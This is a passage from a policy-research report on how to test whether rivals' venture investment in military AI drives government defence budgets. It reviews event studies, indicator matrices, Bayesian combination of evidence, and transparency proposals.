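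They applied this to 12 events between 2001 and 2022, with 14 to 23 companies for each. Expected spending rose by 27.3 per cent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 9.2 per cent after Donald Trump won the 2016 election and 10.1 per cent around a budget deal in 2019. It fell by 6.6 per cent when investors realised that automatic budget cuts were coming in 2013.

An election can therefore move expectations by almost a tenth without any new foreign weapon. AI spending is still a small part of the budget, so even a doubling of it would be very hard to detect among changes of this size.

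These estimates are probably less precise than they look. Amodeo and Briganti used the day defence shares reached their lowest point for the 2013 cuts, and a day five weeks after the Pentagon's announcement for the American campaign against Islamic State. Choosing the date after looking at share prices makes it easier to find a large effect.

### When the response comes before its cause

The 2013 US cuts took effect on 1 March, but defence shares had already hit bottom on 31 January, after official warnings and heavy news coverage. In Europe, Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati (2025), in *Weapons and wealth*, found that defence shares began to gain four trading days before the European Commission announced its rearmament plan on 4 March 2025. Measuring only from the official dates would miss most of the US response and part of the European one.

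Governments also act on expectations, and with AI they may have little else to act on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military AI has relied on "promises and perception rather than capabilities", and that fears of Chinese investment draw on a poor comparison with nuclear weapons. If a promise frightens a rival, researchers need to compare the rival's response with the date of the promise. For example, if China had bought defences in 2024 against the drones that the Pentagon had promised under Replicator, comparing that purchase with the dates of American deliveries would make China appear to have moved first.

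Using earlier dates also lets someone who expects to find a reaction choose the date that fits best, because a programme may have different dates for the first rumour, the announcement, the budget request and the first test. To prevent this, researchers could publish their list of dates before they look at the rival's spending.

### When government demand attracts private money

Since 2018 the US Air Force has run "Open" competitions, in which small companies can propose any technology they think it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied to these or to the Air Force's conventional competitions between 2017 and 2019. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above the cutoff with those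 just below it. These companies should be very similar, so any later difference between them probably comes from the award.

Winning an Open award raised a company's chance of later getting venture funding by about 12 percentage points, more than the average rate in the sample. Conventional awards, for which the Air Force specifies in advance what it wants, had no such effect. Howell and colleagues think the Open awards help companies show investors that a large military customer is interested. The effect may not apply to every company, because among those that had previously applied to a conventional competition, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, size and technology.

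According to Howell and colleagues, Anduril's first US government contract was an Open award in 2019. Anduril had venture backing by then, so the award cannot explain its earliest funding, but later investors knew it had a military customer.

Military buying plans can attract private investors, which can mislead researchers in two ways. China might respond to an American plan to buy drones while the same plan attracts investors to American drone makers. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the investment had alarmed China. Or a Chinese build-up might come first and lead the Pentagon to buy more, which attracts investors. American venture funding and Chinese military spending would then rise together because the Chinese build-up had led to the investment.

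### Two studies of military spending in general

Studies of total military spending have faced the same problems, and two are useful models for research on AI. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, asked how much external threats raise spending. They first estimated each country's probability of entering a fatal military dispute, using characteristics of each country pair such as distance, relative power, trade and type of government. They then tested whether this probability helped explain military spending in 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, after allowing for national income, actual wars, and the spending of friends and potential enemies.

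A rise of one percentage point in the probability of a fatal dispute was associated with a rise of about 3 per cent in military spending. The design's main strength is that it does not measure threat using the spending it is meant to explain. But the country characteristics used to estimate the threat might affect spending in other ways, and most of them change slowly, so a rival's funding round would hardly change the measure.

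A version for AI could use test results and published research to forecast how likely a rival is to field a particular weapon. The researcher could then check whether the rival's funding rounds predict spending beyond what the forecast explains. This would require forecasts that experts made at the time, because anyone forecasting now would know which weapons had worked.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied the relationship from the opposite direction, asking whether military spending makes conflict more or less likely. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Military Spending and War*, uses data on 161 countries over 75 years. In the raw figures, a 12 per cent rise in spending went with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of conflict in the same year. This link almost disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected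 every country in a given year. Fifteen years after the rise in spending, the chance of conflict was about 0.6 percentage points lower.

Benmelech and Monteiro had no instrument or other source of chance variation in spending. They controlled for whether a country had been in conflict the year before, but they could not observe whether its government expected a war. They acknowledge that governments may arm because they see a war coming, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is, so they treat their estimates as upper bounds. They also say their long-run estimates should not be read as causal, although their abstract says that spending leads to less conflict. A separate test on pairs of countries used each pair's combined spending, so it cannot show whether either country reacted to the other.

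Their reasoning about upper bounds could still be useful for AI. Common shocks and government demand usually make a reaction look larger than it is, so a precise study that found almost no link between a rival's AI investment and a state's spending would be fairly good evidence against a large reaction. The main exception is an early reaction, which a researcher who uses the wrong dates can miss entirely. A positive link would be much harder to interpret.

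### Designs that could do better

Five kinds of study could improve on comparing yearly totals, but each depends on an assumption that is often hard to defend.

| Design | Main assumption | Possible with present data? | Closest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event study of a funding round or weapons test | No other important news arrives in the same few days | Yes for share prices, no for yearly budgets | Wars, elections and budget announcements |
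| Comparison of AI with military categories that investors ignore | Both would otherwise have grown at the same rate | Partly, for the United States | Defence and high-technology shares |
| Changes in the supply of capital | Cheap money affects the rival's budget only through AI investment | Barely, because there have been too few booms | Apparently none |
| Comparison of states more and less exposed to the rival | The groups differ only in their exposure to the rival's AI | Not for AI budgets, which few states publish | Research funding in Estonia |
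| Tracing decisions through documents | The records are honest and fairly complete | Yes for public documents, rarely for secret ones | Histories of older weapons programmes |

**Event studies** need a measure that changes within days, such as share prices. When Shield AI first flies its X-BAT fighter, a researcher could check whether shares rise most in the Chinese companies that sell most to China's armed forces, then do the same for Shield AI's funding rounds. If this pattern appeared after test flights but not after funding rounds, it would suggest that investors expect Beijing to respond to demonstrated capability.

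Share prices reflect what investors expect governments to do, which can differ from what governments decide. But they seem to reflect more than the violence of an event. *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026) found that shares in the world's largest arms companies responded very differently to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. A summary on the SAFE Finance Blog reports that the shares gained about 10 percentage points more than expected in the first week after the invasion, and kept those gains. The summary concludes that governments' responses are an important reason such events affect share prices.

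Private companies are a larger obstacle. Amodeo and Briganti assume that investors expect listed and unlisted contractors to benefit equally from a larger budget. That could easily be false in an AI build-up. If the Pentagon cut spending on crewed fighters to buy drones from Anduril, which is unlisted, shares in the established contractors might fall. The method would then record a cut in defence spending when the Pentagon had only changed what it bought.

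**Comparing categories** of military spending can remove the effect of shocks that hit all of them. Comincioli and colleagues made a similar comparison using European shares. Ten days after the rearmament announcement, defence companies had gained over 8 per cent more than expected from the market's movements, while high-technology companies had gained nothing or lost ground. For military AI, a researcher might compare spending on AI-piloted aircraft with spending on artillery shells, which attract little venture capital.

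If spending on the aircraft rises by 30 per cent after a rival's investment boom and spending on shells rises by 20 per cent, the estimated effect of the boom is 10 percentage points. But in a fixed budget, some of the money for the aircraft may have come from shells. If a government moves $10 million from shells to the aircraft, the gap between them grows by $20 million, and the researcher counts the same decision twice. The war in Ukraine has also raised demand for some categories more than others, including shells and small drones. AI-piloted fighters may be a better test than small drones, because the war has provided less evidence that they work.

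**The supply of capital** can change for reasons unrelated to any military threat, such as lower interest rates. If rival governments respond to investment itself, their AI spending should have risen after defence venture funding peaked in 2021, when borrowing was cheap, and slowed after the slump that followed. But Russia invaded Ukraine in between, and low interest rates also make government borrowing cheaper. One boom and one slump are too few to separate these effects.

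In the Air Force competitions, luck partly determined which companies narrowly won and so attracted more venture funding. This variation in funding is hard to use, though, because the winners also had an Air Force award. A foreign government that took an interest in them might be reacting to the award rather than the funding.

**Comparing exposed and less exposed states** works best when a shock comes from outside and affects some states more than others. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) studies Estonia, which borders Russia, before and after war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. It compares 17,952 research funding records from 2000 to 2019 with international research from the same fields and years. It measures dual-use technology and eight kinds of useful capability separately from explicit mentions of war, which followed a different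 trend. A search for words such as "war" could therefore miss a shift towards research with military uses.

Estonia is one country, so anything else that changed its research funding around 2014 could have affected the results. A similar study of AI could compare countries that have disputes with China to countries that do not. But the countries with disputes also face China's ships and missiles, so the researcher would need a period in which China's AI investment changed sharply and the rest of its military did not.

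Alliances also complicate the comparison. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) found that when US military spending rises by one percentage point of national income, NATO allies raise theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years. An ally that buys more AI after a Chinese investment boom may therefore be following the US rather than reacting to China. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, in *Determining military expenditures*, found that comparing countries with each other gave different results from following the same countries over time. They suggest that spending by two hostile powers may depend on their whole relationship and on events in their region.

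**Tracing decisions through documents** is the only one of these designs that could show what officials knew when they chose a programme. Researchers can already compare successive strategies, budget justifications and requests to industry to find when a programme first appears. Ideally, they would find a planning paper, written before the rival tested its weapon, that gives the rival's funding round as the reason for a new programme. They would also need earlier drafts to check whether officials had chosen the programme first and added the rival as a justification later.

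## Which indicators would point to speculative pressure?

No public dataset records whether a government spent money because it feared a rival's start-ups, but researchers can look for signs that would be more likely if it had. The table lists seven such signs and rates how likely each would be if each of the four explanations were the main cause of the spending. The ratings are rough judgements. "Domestic push" includes pressure from investors who want the government as a customer.

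| Indicator | Data source | Speculative pressure | Strategic necessity | Common shock | Domestic push | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing: spending follows a rival's funding news and comes before any test or combat use | Dates of funding rounds, tests and budget plans | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Investors may react to the same event sooner than ministries do |
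| 2. Stated reasons: budget documents cite a rival's investment or plans, not fielded systems | Budget books, strategies, hearings | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Officials name rivals to win money |
| 3. Relative growth: AI lines grow faster than other lines that answer the same threat, such as munitions | Budget lines over several years | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | AI starts from a small base, and definitions change |
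| 4. Haste: purchases run ahead of testing | Contracts, audits, test reports | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely | Funding deadlines also cut testing short |
| 5. Correction: spending falls when a rival's capability proves weaker than believed | Failed tests, revised intelligence, later budgets | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Programmes often outlive the reasons for them |
| 6. Valuations: spending tracks company valuations when the threat is unchanged | Funding databases, share prices, budgets | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Government orders can raise valuations |
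| 7. Exposure: states more exposed to the rival respond more | SIPRI data, national budgets | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Exposed states also face the rival's troops and missiles |

The layout follows *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Heuer advised analysts to put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and ask which evidence helps most in choosing between them. Dhami et al. (2019) explain that intelligence agencies adopted such techniques to help analysts avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. For example, speculative pressure and strategic necessity both predict that the states nearest a rival will arm fastest. Listing both hypotheses in the matrix makes it harder for someone who expects speculative pressure to mistake that pattern for evidence of it.

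### Where single indicators fail

Companies, like officials, cite a rival for their own purposes. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* is a timeline of how talk of a race has helped large technology companies resist rules on competition, privacy and accountability. In one early entry, from November 2017, Eric Schmidt predicted that China would dominate AI industries by 2030. A count of such warnings in congressional hearings could therefore rise because of a regulatory dispute unrelated to weapons.

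Haste can also have other causes, such as funding deadlines. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

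A fall in spending after a correction would be strong evidence of speculative pressure, because the other three explanations do not predict it. The absence of a fall is much weaker evidence against it. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because scientists feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that, unknown to the Americans, Hitler had decided against a major effort in June 1942. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the United States still finished its own. A researcher who looked only for spending cuts after the correction would miss one of the clearest cases of a government arming against an unproven weapon.

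With AI, the correction may never happen. The same article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to copy something nobody can build.

Valuations can understate or overstate speculative pressure. Bego argues that if investors lose confidence in AI companies, governments may feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. Public spending would then rise as valuations fell. Governments can also help to raise valuations. Tech.eu's *UK Ministry of Defence and Bridgepoint unlock £500M in private capital* (2026) reports a partnership between the ministry and an investment firm to bring private money into growing defence companies. If the ministry later buys more from those companies, its spending will seem to be a response to their valuations.

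### Which pairs work best

The best pair of indicators is timing and exposure. If spending follows funding news and precedes any test, strategic necessity is an unlikely cause. If the states most exposed to the rival respond the most, a common shock and a domestic push become less likely explanations.

Some invented numbers show how much the pair adds. Suppose that "likely" in the table means a 60 per cent chance of seeing the sign, "possible" means 30 per cent and "unlikely" means 10 per cent. All four explanations start at 25 per cent. If a researcher sees both signs, and they are independent, the chances multiply:

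- Speculative pressure: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Strategic necessity: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- Common shock: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- Domestic push: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

These add up to 0.48, so the probability of speculative pressure rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 75 per cent. No other pair in the table raises it as much. Stated reasons and haste together would raise it to only 46 per cent. Domestic push would then be equally probable, because lobbying also produces alarming documents and rushed purchases.

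The correction and valuations indicators have a narrower use, which is to tell whether a government is afraid of a rival or caught up in an investment boom. They work best when news about a weapon and news about company valuations point in different directions. The table shows how a government's spending should respond in three such cases.

| Event | If it fears the rival's weapon itself | If it judges the weapon by the rival's valuations | If cheap capital at home drives its spending |
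|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's weapon fails a test, but valuations hold | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Only the rival's companies lose value | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| Only its own companies lose value | Holds | Holds | Falls |

The middle column describes speculative pressure in the strict sense. A government in the first column may still be arming against a weapon that does not exist, but its fear comes from a source other than investors, such as the rival's official plans.

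Such clear cases will be rare. A failed test usually lowers the company's valuation, and a fall in technology shares tends to spread to other countries. Start-ups get a new valuation only when they raise money, so their valuations may be more than a year out of date when a weapon fails a test.

### Two cases

The table below applies the indicators to the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request, with China as the rival, and to Europe's 2026 venture boom, with Russia as the rival. A "supportive" reading points towards speculative pressure. The European money is private, so those readings concern investors' motives.

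| Indicator | US fiscal 2027 request | Europe's 2026 venture boom |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | **Contrary:** armies had already used drones widely in combat | **Contrary:** the boom came after four years of drone warfare in Ukraine |
| Stated reasons | **Contrary:** the Pentagon cites lessons from recent conflicts | **Unknown:** investors publish nothing like a budget justification |
| Relative growth | **Unknown:** the categories changed between years | **Unknown:** the totals count whole companies, not their AI work |
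| Haste | **Supportive:** the Pentagon plans to develop and test drone software at the same time | **Unknown:** it depends on what armies order |
| Correction | **Unknown:** it would take a revised estimate of Chinese AI and several later budgets | **Unknown:** it would take a revised estimate of Russian AI and later funding figures |
| Valuations | **Unknown:** valuations rose, but so did threats | **Supportive:** funding for space and robotics is growing almost as fast |
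| Exposure | **Unknown:** allies do not publish comparable figures | **Unknown:** the available figures cover too many technologies |

In the American case, the strongest argument against speculative pressure is timing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes armed forces moving money into autonomous systems and drone defences after drones had proved decisive in Ukraine. This argument applies less well to the Pentagon's $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, which is not a response to any particular weapon.

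The result for stated reasons depends on which documents a researcher uses. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) linked the proposed rise in the American budget to growing concern at the Pentagon about China's progress in AI. A researcher using news reports instead of budget books might therefore mark this indicator as supportive. But the article described concern about Chinese technology, not Chinese investment, and also mentioned the effect of the war in Ukraine on military thinking.

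The relative growth of AI and munitions spending should be the easiest indicator to measure, since both appear in the same budget. The Department of War asked for $47.0 billion of reconciliation money for munitions, but its overview gives no figures for earlier years. The line between the two categories is also unclear, because the munitions section includes "advanced autonomous munitions systems" alongside 12 established weapons. Some of the other items are plainly strategic necessity, such as $4.8 billion for 373 THAAD missile interceptors, partly to replace those American forces had fired in the past year.

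Haste in procurement is weak evidence of speculative pressure. The Pentagon wants to buy drones while it is still working on the software that will let them operate together, and it expects the software to mature through use with real systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee has warned it against signing multiyear contracts for programmes that "lack design maturity or proven production ability". However, strategic necessity could produce the same haste, because drone designs in Ukraine change within weeks and an army that waited for complete tests might buy something obsolete.

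In Europe, few of the companies' valuations are public, so this indicator relies on funding totals instead. Nexithon Technologies reports that Dealroom projects funding in 2026 to rise by 309 per cent for defence technology, 284 per cent for space and 263 per cent for robotics. Investor enthusiasm explains such similar increases better than fear of Russian AI does. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) also reports strong growth in start-up investment of every kind.

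A general boom in venture capital cannot explain all of the growth in European defence investment, because defence's share of European venture capital rose from 4 per cent to 11.1 per cent in a year. Demand was also rising. In 2025 European NATO members increased their military spending faster than in any year since 1953, which a SIPRI researcher quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter attributed to a wish for self-reliance and to American pressure. Even if European investors are speculating, that would show only that Europe could be a source of speculative pressure, not whether it alarms anyone in Moscow.

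Headline figures on exposure can easily mislead. *Europe's Defense Tech Boom* (Atanasova, 2026) summarises a study of ten countries on NATO's eastern side, from Finland to Bulgaria. From 2024 to 2026, 32 per cent of their venture capital went to "tough tech", a broad category that includes defence, compared with 16 per cent in the rest of Europe. The ten governments spend an average of 3.3 per cent of national income on defence, compared with a NATO average of 2.9 per cent.

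This looks like a stronger response from the countries nearest Russia. But space and quantum technology received 84 per cent of the $1.7 billion that tough-tech companies in the ten countries had raised by early October 2026. Drones, ground robots, advanced materials, and command and surveillance systems together received 2 per cent, or about $34 million. A Finnish quantum computing company may attract investors because the country has good physicists, regardless of what Russia does. The governments' higher defence spending is better evidence of a reaction to Russia, but Russia's army alone would be enough to explain it.

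### Combining the readings

Researchers can combine readings with Bayes' rule by giving each one a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the reading is under speculative pressure than otherwise. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and takes three readings:

- AI lines grew faster than munitions lines (ratio of 2).
- Budget documents cited fielded weapons (ratio of 0.5).
- The government bought systems before it had finished testing them (ratio of 3).

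If the readings are independent, the odds become 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of speculative pressure. This is a probability of 75 per cent.

Fast growth and hasty buying are probably not independent, though. Whatever the reason for the increase, an office whose budget suddenly grows has to spend the money quickly and may buy before it has finished testing. Suppose the chance of hasty buying is 60 per cent under speculative pressure and 20 per cent otherwise, which gives the ratio of 3. Among governments whose AI budgets have already grown fast, the chances might be 90 per cent and 60 per cent, a ratio of only 1.5. The odds are then 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 60 per cent. If fast growth fully explained the hasty buying, this third reading would add no evidence and the odds would be even again.

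The ratios also depend on which alternative explanation the analyst compares with speculative pressure. Hasty buying may be a good reason to favor speculative pressure over strategic necessity, but it is a poor reason to favor it over lobbying.

Nobody can look these ratios up. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) apply the method to historical case studies and caution that researchers cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously. They still find it useful when scholars disagree, because writing down the numbers lets them see exactly where they differ. For example, two analysts might agree on every reading of the American request but disagree about how often officials cite a rival they do not fear.

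### Existing ways to monitor military AI

Published proposals mostly measure how much military AI there is, which is easier than finding out why governments pay for it. Michael Wallace's test for an arms race, as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes it, is whether military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. Applied only to AI budget lines, the test would resemble the relative growth indicator. But almost any new programme passes that threshold in its early years, so a researcher would need to compare AI with other new programmes too.

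In June 2026, the *Global Military AI Tracker*, an online database, documented military AI activity in all 73 countries it covered. Because this result is the same for every country, it cannot show whether those more exposed to a rival respond more. The tracker also records that 54 of the countries have a strategy or policy on military AI. The dates of those documents might be more useful, because researchers could check whether the most exposed countries adopted them first.

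Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers public investment in AI by American agency and by European sector, which could help measure relative growth. The usefulness of these data depends on a stable definition of AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a workshop of more than 150 experts, who identified the lack of an accepted definition as a central problem. One participant, Dan Rock, pointed out that investment figures may not reflect AI's value because AI is cheap to copy once developed.

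*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes using software to estimate how much AI helps officials write public documents, including articles in military journals. A monitoring group could repeat the analysis every month on the same sources, using selection rules it had published in advance. The results would show how widely officials use AI, but not what they buy or whom they fear. The paper warns that rivals might misread the results as evidence of faster adoption and speed up their own adoption in response.

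Some proposals go beyond public data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses inspecting military factories and accessing private financial data. Inspections would help most with correcting mistaken fears, because they could show that a feared weapon did not exist. According to the paper, these measures would probably face political resistance, and inspectors may struggle to look for weapons nobody has thought of yet.

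### Which disclosures would help most

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control treaties are rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. The most practical disclosures would therefore cover when and why a programme began, but not how the weapon works.

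For each large AI programme, a government could publish the date officials first proposed it and whether the threat they had in mind was in service, only tested, or only expected. Releasing this after three or four years would reveal little of military value. It would help more than any other disclosure because it would give the timing indicator dates from before the public request.

Governments could also recalculate earlier years' figures whenever they change what counts as AI, and state how many planned tests a system had completed before they bought it. To measure exposure to China, researchers would need several countries to use the same definition of AI. Japan, South Korea and Australia would be a useful start, because their exposure differs.

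NATO could make European spending easier to interpret by publishing more detail. Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026) reports that the alliance does not break down its members' spending figures. Members have promised to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035, and up to 1.5 points of that can go to loosely defined security costs. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily towards its target. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether an increase in a European government's spending went to AI or to roads.

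Data firms could make three changes without revealing any secrets:

- Keep old editions of their databases available, so that researchers can see what a foreign analyst would have read at the time.
- Mark funding rounds that involve a public investor, a government loan or a recent military contract.
- Report what share of each company's sales goes to armed forces.

Earlier editions of the data matter most for establishing timing, since a government can react only to figures it has seen. Labelling public money in the data would help researchers interpret valuations, because they could check whether private investors moved before governments did.

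Voluntary reporting by governments already has some support. CNAS (2021) recommends confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps such as sharing information and giving notice of activities to reduce the risk of accidental conflict. *Trust by Design?* calls for voluntary reporting on military AI. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the UN Secretary-General has asked an advisory board on disarmament to study confidence-building and transparency in 2026 and 2027, though not specifically for AI. These proposals aim to prevent misunderstandings, but a common reporting form could also explain budgets if governments had to state what threat each programme was meant to meet.
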